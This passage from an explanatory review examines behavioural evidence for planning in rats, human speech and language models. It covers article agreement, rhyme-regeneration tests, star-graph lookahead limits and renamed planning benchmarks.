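Hull's theory could still explain why the rat presses less. The sight of the lever might trigger a covert eating response, which now causes nausea and discourages pressing. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made this explanation less plausible by training rats on two actions in the same box, each of which earned a different food. After one food lost its value, the rats mostly avoided the action that had produced it. A general reaction to the box would have affected both actions. But this shows only that an action depends on the value of its outcome. Pressing a lever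 takes one step, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an animal can arrange several steps in advance.

### Choosing in two steps

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task in which people make two choices in sequence. On each trial, a person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, while B has the opposite odds. On that screen, the person makes another choice and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning change slowly, so people have to keep learning.

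Suppose that someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen by the rarer route and wins. A person who simply repeats whatever was followed by a reward will choose A again. A person who considers where each option leads will want to return to the blue screen, and B is the better way to get there. Researchers call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based, because the second uses a model of the task's transitions. The two strategies favour different choices on the next trial:

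| What happened after the last choice | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

People repeated their first choice more often after a reward, as the model-free strategy predicts, but the effect of reward also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues concluded that people use both strategies. Many other researchers adopted the task and often treated this dependence on the transition as a sign of planning.

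In 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan used simulations to show that this sign can be misleading, partly because the analysis compares each trial only with the one before. In some versions of the task, one screen is much better than the other for many trials in a row. A model-free learner gradually comes to prefer the option that usually leads there, and when it chooses that option, the most likely result is a common transition followed by a reward. It then tends to repeat the choice because of what it learned over many earlier trials, but comparing only successive trials can make the repetition look like a response to the latest transition. Akam, Costa and Dayan found that a correction to the analysis could deal with this problem.

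Their other examples are more difficult to rule out. A learner can treat the result of the last trial as a cue, and find out by trial and error which option tends to pay off after each cue. It ends up with four habits:

- After a win on the blue screen, choose B.
- After a loss on the blue screen, choose A.
- After a win on the pink screen, choose A.
- After a loss on the pink screen, choose B.

These habits reproduce every result in the table's model-based column. Someone with these habits who chose A, reached blue by the rare route and won will switch to B without considering where B leads. Another simulated strategy infers which screen is currently better and has a fixed response for each possibility. Both strategies can look like planning even under more sophisticated analyses.

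This is a practical case of the formal equivalence between planners and tables, with a table small enough to learn. An experimenter can make the table fail by reversing the transitions, so that A usually leads to blue. A planner that notices the change can use it at once, but a learner with the four habits has to replace them, because they are now wrong. Adjusting at once therefore rules out those four habits, though perhaps not a larger set that includes a cue for the reversal.

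### Plans in speech

Psychologists have long inferred plans from speech, which is closer than lever pressing to what a language model does. In the early twentieth century, many behaviourists explained sequences of movement as reflex chains, in which the sensation caused by one movement triggers the next. The neurophysiologist Karl Lashley rejected this explanation in 1951. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) summarises his case: movements can continue when sensory feedback is interrupted, some sequences are too fast for feedback to trigger each element, and people make errors that suggest plans for what comes later. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* gives typing and playing an instrument as examples of such fast sequences.

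Lashley also composed a sentence in which one sound stands for "wright", "right", "rite" and "write". The sound's meaning and the words around it change each time, so the sound alone can't determine what follows. This is a good argument against a chain in which each element depends only on the one before. It is a weaker argument against a system that reacts to everything said so far, since such a system could use the earlier words to identify which "right" is meant.

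Exchange errors are better evidence. Someone who means to say "put the book on the table" might say "put the table on the book". "Table" comes out three words early, so it must have been available before its turn, and "book" then takes its place. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that nouns usually swap with nouns and verbs with verbs. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* explains related errors, in which a later word intrudes early, by supposing that the speaker retrieves the most strongly activated word of the right category, which is sometimes a word meant for later.

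Errors can also reveal the order in which a speaker prepares the parts of an utterance. Rosenbaum and colleagues give the example of a baseball announcer who says "two out and one runs". The plural ending has moved from "out" to "run", but the announcer pronounces it "z", as in "runs", rather than "s", as in "outs". The speaker apparently prepared the plural ending before its pronunciation.

Psychologists have also measured how long people take to start speaking. If people work out the end of a sentence before they begin, a harder ending should delay the start. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, tested this by asking people to add two-digit numbers and say the sum alone, at the start of a sentence, or at the end of one, as in "The answer is 58". People who put the sum at the end could have started talking before they finished the arithmetic. Without time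 pressure, however, harder sums delayed the start of all three kinds of utterance and did not lengthen the speech itself. When a deadline pushed people to start sooner, harder sums delayed the start and lengthened the speech, which suggests that people did some of the calculation while they talked.

How far ahead people plan the same sentence can therefore depend on the circumstances. Other experiments have found less advance planning. In studies of simple sentences described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, harder words at the end sometimes did not delay the start of speech. A delay is useful evidence that the speaker planned those words before starting, but the absence of a delay may only mean that the speaker planned them later.

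Rosenbaum and colleagues extend the idea of a plan to single movements. In their model of reaching, a person first selects the posture in which the movement will end and then fills in the postures on the way. A writer who picks a rhyme word and then composes a line to reach it would work in the same order.

### Which measures work for language models

Speech onset times have no direct counterpart in a standard transformer, because every token passes through the same number of layers. The time a program takes to return a token depends on things like the hardware and the length of the text. A model that writes out its reasoning may write more for a harder problem, but that measures planning done in the text. Accuracy might be a partial substitute for timing. If a model writes "The answer is" before giving a sum, it runs through its layers several more times than if it begins with the sum. If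 the added words made it more accurate, it might be using the extra tokens to calculate, although the familiar wording might also improve accuracy.

Lashley's arguments from feedback do not carry over either, because a language model always has its last token before it computes the next. Errors are more promising evidence, since a researcher can see the probability of every possible token, not only the chosen one. An unexpectedly high probability for "rabbit" in the middle of a line would resemble a speaker saying a later word too early, but the word "carrot" in the previous line could also raise that probability without any planning.

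A researcher could apply devaluation to a language model by telling it not to use the word "rabbit" and checking whether the start of its line changes. But the instruction would be part of the present input, so the model might simply react to it. Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem by changing the food's value while the lever was absent. The nearest equivalent would be to train the model on unrelated texts to avoid the word, then test it on the original couplet without the instruction. This training might still change how the model handles other words.

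The two-step task is easy to present as text, but Akam, Costa and Dayan's objection is stronger in that form. The prompt can contain every earlier choice and reward, so the model has all the information it needs to use the last result as a cue. It may also have read descriptions of the task during training. Reversing the transitions would help, as would the unfamiliar problems researchers use to test what models can do beyond their training.

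## Do earlier words show that a later word was planned?

Reaction times reveal little about a transformer, but its words can still show signs of adjustment to a word it hasn't written yet. For example, a writer who consistently chooses correctly between "a" and "an" seems to have already chosen the noun. A line of verse can start preparing for its last word several words earlier. Researchers have tested models for both kinds of adjustment using only their outputs.

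### Choosing an article before its noun

Hanna and Ameisen gave three tasks of this kind to Qwen-3 models of six sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt leads up to a particular noun or number and stops just before a short word that must agree with it.

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | "an accountant" | 458 (353 "a", 105 "an") |
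| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | "is 1" | 360 (mostly "are") |
| el/la | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | "el pulpo" | 411 (223 "el", 188 "la") |

The a/an prompts describe 108 professions and 350 concrete nouns. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions, then Hanna and Ameisen checked them by hand and rewrote some that were too vague. A program generated the is/are prompts from pairs of numbers between 1 and 9 and a list of ten animals. Only 8 of the 36 possible pairs differ by one, so "is" should be correct in about 80 of the 360 prompts. The Spanish example describes the octopus as the sea animal with eight tentacles. The Spanish word for octopus is masculine, so it takes "el" rather than "la".

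In the a/an and el/la tasks, each prompt began with one completed example, chosen at random from the same dataset. For instance, "Someone who provides treatment for physical or mental conditions is a therapist" might come before "Someone who heals sick pets is". The example showed the models the format; without one, they wrote something other than an article. A model could copy the article from the example. But only 23% of the a/an items take "an", so a model that copied would write "an" about 23% of the time, regardless of the coming noun.

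Hanna and Ameisen report recall separately for "a" and "an". Recall for "an" is the share of prompts requiring "an" on which the model writes it. A single accuracy figure would be misleading, because a model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the prompts without looking ahead. Its recall would be 1 for "a" but 0 for "an".

The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". Recall of "an" rose through the middle sizes and passed 0.8 at 14B, far above what copying would produce. Recall of "a" was above 0.8 in every model, but this is weak evidence of planning, since a model would also write "a" by default.

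The is/are task gave a similar pattern, except that smaller models succeeded. All the models did well on "are". On "is", the two smallest failed, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the models from 8B upwards were perfect. In Spanish, recall of the less common "la" never exceeded 0.6. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may not be capable enough in languages other than English and Chinese. The Spanish prompts may also allow a shortcut, since a model could get "el pulpo" right by repeating the "El" that opens the sentence.

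A model that writes the wrong article may still have planned a noun. If it planned "bookkeeper", "a" was correct, even though the dataset expected "an accountant". This could explain some of the mid-sized models' errors. It is a poor explanation for a model that never wrote "an", because that model would have had to plan a noun beginning with a consonant for all 105 descriptions. The is/are task avoids this problem because only one verb form is correct.

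### Knowing the number and still writing the wrong verb

A small model might write "are" before "1" because it can't subtract 4 from 5, in which case its error wouldn't be evidence about whether it plans. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by supplying the verb themselves and letting the model continue.

Every model gave the correct number every time when given the correct verb, and the smaller models still did so almost every time when given the wrong one. When these smaller models chose the verb themselves, they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". So they could work out that one dog remained, but this didn't guide their choice of the verb just before the number.

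The base versions of Qwen-3, which lack instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to follow requests), also gave the correct number after a wrong verb, but none of them, even at 14B, reached high recall on "is". The instruction-tuned versions did. The base versions were slightly better on the a/an task. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to training data, because the a/an sentences resemble ordinary text, while instruction tuning puts more emphasis on mathematics. Whether a model looks ahead can therefore depend on how often its training has required it to in that kind of sentence, as well as on its size.

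The forced-verb test doesn't show when the model does the subtraction. The model runs through all its layers again between the verb and the number, so it may do the subtraction only then, which would be improvisation. Or it may have the answer before the verb and fail to use it, which would be forward planning without backward planning. Both produce "there are 1 dog". A prompt that asks for the number at once, such as "Number of dogs left:", would show whether the model needs the extra word to do the subtraction. Even if it didn't, it might still delay the subtraction when it has a verb to write first.

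The forced-article results are harder to interpret. Given the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the intended noun more than 80% of the time, and smaller ones did so moderately often. But supplying "an" is a hint, because it rules out every noun that begins with a consonant sound. Given the wrong article, even the best models produced the intended noun only 30% to 40% of the time. They may not have known the noun, or they may have switched to one that fitted the article.

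Hanna and Ameisen suggest that when a model writes the intended noun after the wrong article, it may have planned that noun so strongly that the article couldn't change it. The is/are results give reason to doubt this, because the models that kept most firmly to the correct number were the small ones, and that number had not affected the verb they had just written. A model can also keep to a word because it computes the word late, without using the grammar in between.

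The larger Qwen-3 models, at 14B and 32B, were much less accurate after the wrong verb. Given "is" where "are" was correct, they tended to write "1", which agreed with the verb but was the wrong answer. Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 3 27B, using questions such as how many keys are left when 4 out of 7 are lost. When the model chose the verb itself, it was right in at least 97.5% of cases. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt, it never answered "1". The large Qwen-3 models and Gemma 3 27B all choose the verb well themselves, yet they react to a wrong verb in opposite ways. A model's reaction to a wrong verb is therefore a poor guide to how it chooses the verb itself.

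### A direct link from the description to "an"

High recall of "an" still doesn't establish that a model represented "accountant" before it wrote the article. The model could also achieve high recall if it had learned to associate phrases like "financial records" with "an" and chose the noun only after writing the article.

Hanna and Ameisen chose tasks that the models had probably met in training, because models tend to do better on such tasks. This suits a test of whether a model can look ahead at all, but it also makes a learned link more likely. The exact sentences were mostly new, so the link would have to depend on the general meaning of a description rather than on a memorised string. A model with 14 billion parameters has room for many such links.

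In the is/are task, a model could also rely on a cue instead of the answer. "Is" is correct exactly when the second number is one less than the first, so a model could learn eight pairs of numbers, or learn to notice that two numbers are neighbours. The second rule is hard to tell apart from planning, because noticing that 5 and 4 are neighbours already amounts to working out that one dog is left, even if the model never represents the numeral "1". Problems with several steps would rule out a list of pairs. For example, if 9 dogs become 6 and then 1, no two neighbouring numbers in the prompt reveal the answer.

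For articles, a better control would use invented nouns. Suppose one prompt explains that "ordel" means accountant and "tamrick" means vet, and a second prompt swaps the two meanings. Both prompts then end with "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an ordel" for the first and "a tamrick" for the second. A rule that depends only on which words the prompt contains, such as a link from "financial records" to "an", would give the same article both times, because the two prompts contain the same words. To get both right, a model has to work out which noun matches the description and use its first sound before writing it. It might retrieve only that sound, so success would not quite show that the model had the whole noun in advance.

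Hanna and Ameisen consider a different objection, that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word made of several tokens. The article would then be the first piece of that word, and the model could get it right without planning. They reply that the models also succeed on "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number much less plausibly form one unit. This is a good reply for the larger models, which pass both tasks, but it doesn't rule out a learned link in either task.

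The agreement tests are therefore more informative when a model fails. A model that can supply the number but always writes "are" isn't using the number to choose the verb. This rules out backward planning for that sentence, as well as any comparison of candidates that guides the verb, but learned habit, improvisation and forward planning alone all remain possible. Success on familiar prompts rules out a model that always uses the more common form, but a learned link could produce the same behaviour as any of the remaining explanations. Success with invented nouns as well would rule out the learned link. It would also rule out improvisation and forward planning alone, because neither lets the coming noun affect the article. Hanna and Ameisen instead tested the noun's role by changing the models' internal states.

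### Filling in the end of a line again

An article comes only one word before its noun, but Maar and colleagues devised a test that covers a whole line of verse. They reasoned that if a model wrote a line to suit a rhyme, the line should still lead towards that rhyme when nothing else in the text points to it.

The researchers chose ten families of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "night" or "boat". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote first lines ending in words from each family, and the researchers set aside 20 lines per family for testing. They tested 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, producing 1,000 couplets per rhyme family. The researchers then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the same model supply the last word again. They counted how often the new word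 belonged to the original rhyme family.

One of their examples shows the procedure, although its rhyme is not among the ten. After the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the first line and the last word removed, the model sees only this:

"And stood for years, enduring every"

Nothing here mentions a brick or a rhyme. "Storm", "season" and "hardship" would all be natural continuations. "Trick" would be odd, since a house doesn't usually endure tricks, so this line would probably count as a miss on most attempts. The model seems to have reached "every" and then needed a rhyme for "brick". Other second lines from the same model are just as strained, including "And stood for many years, a steadfast trick" and "And stood for years, a testament to stick".

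The same model did better with a first line that ended in "softly weep". One of its second lines was "While smiles mask the tears that in secret they keep". Without its last word, the line is still likely to end in "keep", though "shed" and "hide" are also likely, so many attempts to finish it would count as returns to the rhyme family.

Some refilled words will rhyme by accident, so Maar and colleagues needed a baseline. They used the average frequency of the other rhyme families. Suppose that of 1,000 lines written to rhyme with "night", 200 are refilled with a word from that family, and 90 with words from the other nine families combined. The rate of return is 20%, and the baseline is 90 ÷ 9 = 10 lines, or 1%. (These numbers are invented.)

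The baseline is fair when averaged over all ten families. Write q(g | f) for the share of lines written for family f that are refilled with a word from family g. The average rate of return R and the baseline C are then:

R = (1/10) Σ_f q(f | f) and C = (1/90) Σ_f Σ_{g≠f} q(g | f)

If the lines carry no trace of the rhyme they were written for, q(g | f) is the same number p_g for every f. Each p_g then appears nine times in the sum for C, so both R and C equal (1/10) Σ_g p_g. The comparison can mislead for a single family, because words like "night" and "light" end many lines of verse and so may score above the average of the other families even in lines written for a different rhyme.

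Maar and colleagues found rates of return above chance in all 23 models, and they take this as evidence of successful backward planning even in models with 1 billion parameters. Their measures of planning and the models' ability to rhyme generally rose with model size and instruction tuning. The result doesn't seem to come from how the models split words into tokens, because it changed little when the researchers kept only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model.

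They also counted every couplet, including those that failed to rhyme. If they had kept only the couplets that rhymed, a model that improvises could have appeared to plan. Some of its lines would happen to leave room for a word like "night", and it would be most likely to finish those lines with a rhyme, so the sample would contain too many of them.

Counting returns to a rhyme family rather than to the exact word helps in a similar way. An improvising model chooses its last word partly to suit the words before it, so it would often choose the same word again without planning. But the first line fixes the rhyme family before the second begins. However, the test can't distinguish a model that had already chosen "night" from one that only favoured words with that sound.

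### Shared topic between the lines

The lines about weeping also suggest how a model could pass without planning. Maar and colleagues list five second lines that Gemma 2 9B wrote to follow "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep". All five end in "keep", and four contain "secret" or "secrets". A planner might have introduced secrets in order to reach "keep", but a model that only continued the topic could also have written "keep", because silence and hidden tears suggest secrets, and people keep secrets.

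This matters for the test because the second line can still reveal the topic after the first line is deleted. If the first line ends in "boat", both lines are probably about water, and a model that reads only the second may well supply "boat" or "afloat". Words from the other rhyme families are less likely to appear in such a line, so the rate of return would be above the baseline even if the rhyme had no influence on the middle of the line. The risk is greater if many first lines in a family end in the same word. Maar and colleagues replaced the training lines for some families for this reason, but they describe no such correction for the test lines.

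The control has to keep the topic and change the rhyme. A couplet from Ma and Rui would work well. Its first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and they suggest "and hoped that dawn would end the night" as the second. Even with "night" removed, the rest of the second line makes that word easy to guess. Replacing "fright" with "dread" keeps the scene almost the same, but "night" no longer rhymes. A researcher could collect second lines for both versions, delete the first lines and the last words, have the missing words guessed from what remains, and compare how often the guesses rhyme with "fright". If the topic explains the rhyming guesses, the two rates should be about equal. If the rhyme shaped the middle of the line, the rate should be higher for lines written after "fright".

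A second control would leave the first line unchanged and ask for a sentence of prose to follow it. This keeps the topic identical, whereas "fright" and "dread" differ slightly in meaning. However, prose differs from verse in other ways, and a model writing verse may choose poetic words like "night" whatever the rhyme. Using both controls would be safer. In a related comparison, Maar and colleagues keep the first line the same and change the rhyme by altering the model's activations, but this no longer tests outputs alone.

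Unless the topic is held constant, the regeneration test doesn't rule out any of the five hypotheses. It does make one kind of improvisation unlikely, in which neither the topic nor the rhyme of the first line affects the middle of the second. If the topic is held constant, a rate above chance would count against improvisation and against forward planning alone, because in both the middle words don't depend on the rhyme. Backward planning would remain possible, with or without a comparison of candidates.

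Some learned habits would also produce this result. Many couplets end with "in the night", so a model could learn to write "in the" late in a line whenever the previous line ended in a word that rhymes with "night", without representing "night" itself. The refilled word would then often be "night". This explanation would be less plausible if the first lines had unusual endings, for which verse has no stock phrases.

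A model may have planned a line's last word even if the rate of return is low, because the line only has to make that word acceptable, and many other words may be acceptable too. "His hunger was like a starving" can end in "rabbit", but "wolf" or "dog" would fit at least as well, so a model that saw only those words might rarely choose "rabbit". The test therefore measures how strongly the earlier words predict the rhyme, which may greatly understate how much the rhyme guided the writing. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets, but they studied internal states, so a difference in method may explain part of the disagreement.

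## What do failures and limits of performance show?

Mistakes like "there are 1 dog" can reveal more about a model's mechanism than correct sentences do. Researchers can look for them by making a task harder in one respect at a time and noting where a model starts to fail.

Failures can help show which mechanism a model uses, because different mechanisms fail on different problems. A model that has memorised solutions should fail on new problems, even easy ones. A model that follows a cue should fail when the cue is missing or misleading. A model that works through several steps internally should solve short problems but fail on long ones. This is because a step that needs an earlier step's result generally has to happen in a later layer, and the number of layers is fixed. Writing a step down removes this limit, since the model then starts again at its first layer with the result in its input.

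The same mistake can come from a lack of knowledge, capacity or planning. A model that writes "an" where the noun should be "vet" may not know the word, may be unable to retrieve it in time to choose the article, or may be able to do so but retrieve it only after writing the article. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to supply the missing knowledge, shorten the problem or let the model write out its steps, and see which change helps.

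### A path with one difficult choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task with only one difficult step. It uses a graph in the shape of a star, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. Each node has a number as its label. The prompt lists the links between nodes in random order, then gives the centre and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Here is a small example with invented labels:

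- Links: 5→66, 7→12, 40→3, 31→5, 7→31, 12→40
- Centre: 7. Goal: 66.
- Answer: 7, 31, 5, 66

Once the model has written 31, the rest is easy, because only one link leads onwards from each node. The difficult choice is between 12 and 31, since both are linked to the centre and nothing nearby shows which is right. The simplest solution is to work back from the goal: 66 comes from 5, 5 comes from 31, and 31 comes from the centre. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) also says that predicting 31 here requires looking ahead along the arm.

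Standard training gives a model an easier way to learn most of the answer. The model predicts each token with all the correct earlier tokens in view, a method called teacher forcing. When it predicts 5, it can already see 31, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 31 and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

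Once a model has learned this shortcut, only the first node after the centre can still train it to work back from the goal. That training signal is poor because the model gets no credit for a method that is nearly right. If there are c possible operations at each of l steps, and one wrong operation spoils the answer, the model has to find one combination out of c^l. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, that is one in 100,000.

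Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on up to 200,000 graphs until they reproduced every training answer. The models included GPT-2 Large, an older language model from OpenAI, and one based on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as if they had picked an arm at random and followed it, which is 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. To check whether they were doing this, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. The models then followed that arm to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on some graphs with many arms.

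These results show that the models could read the list of links, but the goal had no useful influence on their first choice, so they weren't planning their paths. When the researchers reversed the answer, so that it ran from the goal to the centre, even models trained from scratch learned the task. They could therefore take each backward step if they wrote down the result. This doesn't show that they could take several steps without writing them down, but another experiment suggests that some could. When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct earlier tokens during training, which made the shortcut impossible, some models learned to solve the easier graphs in the original direction. So the training method, not a lack of capacity, caused the earlier failure on those graphs.

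### How many steps a model can take without writing

Later studies have confirmed the failure and looked for ways to avoid it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again reports chance-level accuracy when each prompt contains a new graph. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares several training objectives. On a graph with five arms of length five, only a model also trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy.

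In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked for only the first node after the centre, so there were no later tokens on which the model could use the shortcut. They ignored arms of two nodes, where the answer is simply the node linked to the goal. They also trained each model on arms of a single length, so that it couldn't build up from easier graphs to harder ones.

A small transformer trained from scratch learned to solve graphs with arms three nodes long, but not four. After further training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved arms of five nodes. Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4, so they put worked examples in its prompt and turned off its written reasoning, and it solved arms of seven. These figures are generous, because the researchers counted a length as solved if accuracy was detectably above chance for at least one number of arms.

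The limit seems to come more from difficulty in learning than from a lack of capacity. Some models that had learned on shorter arms went on to beat chance on arms of up to eight nodes, although models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight never did. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help it learn longer arms. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the path back from the goal needed only 20 training updates to solve arms that required 20 steps of lookahead. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers, trained on a mix of easy and hard graphs, managed at least 15 steps of lookahead without writing anything out.

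Wrong answers provide some evidence of how the models worked. A model that guesses should name one of the centre's other neighbours. But when trained models faced arms that were too long for them, many of their errors were nodes further along the correct arm. For Qwen 2.5-7B, these made up 95% of errors. A model that worked back from the goal and stopped too soon would make the same kind of error.

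Success on this task still doesn't quite meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, because the goal is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to select it. In Xu and colleagues' version, the model also writes only one node, so it has no later word to plan for. The task measures how many dependent steps a model can take before it writes anything. A planner may need this ability, but many systems that don't plan need it too.

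### Answering through the choice of language

In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) measured a similar ability with everyday problems. One of their 4,000 items might tell a model to answer an unrelated question in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if 2 + 5 is greater. The first word of the reply shows which sum the model treated as greater, before it can write out any working. The items cover eight kinds of reasoning, including arithmetic, cause and effect, and what other people believe.

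Hagendorff and Fabi tested 18 models from 2025 or earlier, leaving out those that reason in writing before they answer. GPT-4.5 did best, answering about 75% correctly. Grok-2 scored 67.2%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 65.6%, almost the same score as the much smaller 70B version. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21.7% and Llama 4 Scout 11.5%.

Scores could fall well below 50% with only two options because the items were in English but the correct language was never English. A model that always stayed in English would score 0%, and one that always switched would score 100%, even if neither computed the sums. The lowest scores probably reflect a tendency to stay in English more than an inability to add small numbers.

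As a control, Hagendorff and Fabi ran 800 items for which English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. They take this as evidence that the models were solving the problems and not just reacting to a cue to switch languages. This result does count against constant switching, but a model that nearly always stays in English would also do well on these items. A fairer measure would average each model's scores on the two versions, since always switching and never switching would then both score 50%. If GPT-4.5 matched the 86.5% average on the English items, its combined score would be about 81%. On the same assumption, GPT-3.5 Turbo would score 54%, barely better than chance.

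Hagendorff and Fabi also wrote 500 addition problems with increasingly large numbers, to see whether performance would fall. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% and declined only slightly. However, every problem told the model to answer in English if a stated sum was right, and otherwise in another language. The stated sum was always wrong, so a model could get full marks by always following the last instruction. Even a model that used the numbers would need only a rough estimate, because the stated sum was usually about 20% too high or too low. They suspect that GPT-4o mini, which averaged 85.8%, used a shortcut, and acknowledge they can't reliably tell when models do so.

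The benchmark gives a rough lower bound on how much the best models can compute without writing. They can probably solve a short problem and use the result to choose a language before they write anything. The benchmark gives no upper bound, because a model may solve the problem and still reply in English by default. It also provides little evidence of planning, since a model can use the sums in the prompt to choose German without representing any particular word that comes later in its reply.

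### Planning problems with the names removed

Other researchers have tested planning in the stricter, problem-solving sense. In Blocksworld, a standard problem of this kind, the solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A language model could have been trained on many solutions to such problems, so it might produce a plausible plan from familiar phrases without working out what each move does.

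PlanBench, a widely used set of planning problems, includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the actions and relations but keeps the rules. In the version used by *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3". Conventional planning programs are unaffected, because they use only the rules. If a language model solves the original problems but not the renamed ones, it must have relied partly on the names.

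Early language models did very badly on renamed problems. Some solved none, according to Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and several studies argued that language models cannot plan. Newer models do much better. Corrêa and colleagues gave them 360 new problems of eight kinds, many far harder than those in PlanBench. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench. They also made a second version of every problem, in which random strings replaced all the names, and used a program to check the plans.

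| Solver | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

PlanBench problems are now easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved an average of about 97% of problems across four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld.

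A lower score on renamed problems doesn't prove that a model wasn't planning when it solved the originals. Meaningful names help a solver keep track of what each action does, and a person would probably also make more mistakes with "act3" than with "stack". A high score is easier to interpret, but the model may have recognised the problem despite the new names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, including Blocksworld.

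However, recognition doesn't seem to explain most of its success. When random names replaced the original ones, its score fell from 141 to 134 problems on the four kinds it never recognised, and from 104 to 97 on the four it did. A model that depended on recognition should have lost more where it recognised nothing, but the loss was seven problems in both groups. The comparison is rough, since the kinds of problem differ in other ways and scores can vary by chance. Gemini 3 Pro even solved four more Blocksworld problems with random names than with the original ones.

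Most of the high scores in the table came from models that reason at length in writing before they give a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more for renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Its text shows that in Blocksworld it often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks. In Maar and colleagues' terms, working out a plan in writing like this is explicit planning. The scores are good evidence that a model can plan when it can write notes to itself, but they don't show how much of a plan it could hold in its activations.

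They also don't settle Kambhampati and colleagues' objection about constant time per token, because a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers can do far more computation than one that must answer at once. A researcher could turn off written reasoning and ask only for the first action, but in Blocksworld many first actions are acceptable, and simple rules of thumb can do fairly well. Xu and colleagues used star graphs partly to avoid this problem.

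### Wrong moves and inaccurate maps

A planner can also fail because it is wrong about its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such failures in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They showed it a text grid marking the walls, the goal and the model's current position. The model reasoned briefly in writing and then moved one square. The researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal.

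Arghal and colleagues had first tried grids in which fog hid the unexplored squares. Both GPT-OSS-20B and a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, headed for known dead ends, and GPT-OSS-20B also ran into walls. The researchers set these grids aside because they couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of direction towards the goal.

With the whole grid visible, accuracy fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. This drop is weak evidence about the mechanism, since almost any pathfinding method would do worse in a maze. The researchers therefore also reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference across 300 pairs of grids.

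That is good evidence against simple habits such as preferring to move right, and it makes it unlikely that the model memorised the layouts. It is not evidence against a rule such as "step towards the goal unless there is a wall in the way", because that rule works equally well in a mirror image. A model that followed it would do well in open grids and badly in mazes, as GPT-OSS-20B did. To rule out such a rule, a researcher would need to look separately at the squares where the shortest path first leads away from the goal.

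Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its incorrect moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour loosely resembles that of Adams's overtrained rats, which kept pressing a lever for food that had lost its value. But the experiment isn't a devaluation test, because the researchers didn't first reward the model for collecting keys and then make keys worthless. A distracted planner might also make some of these detours.

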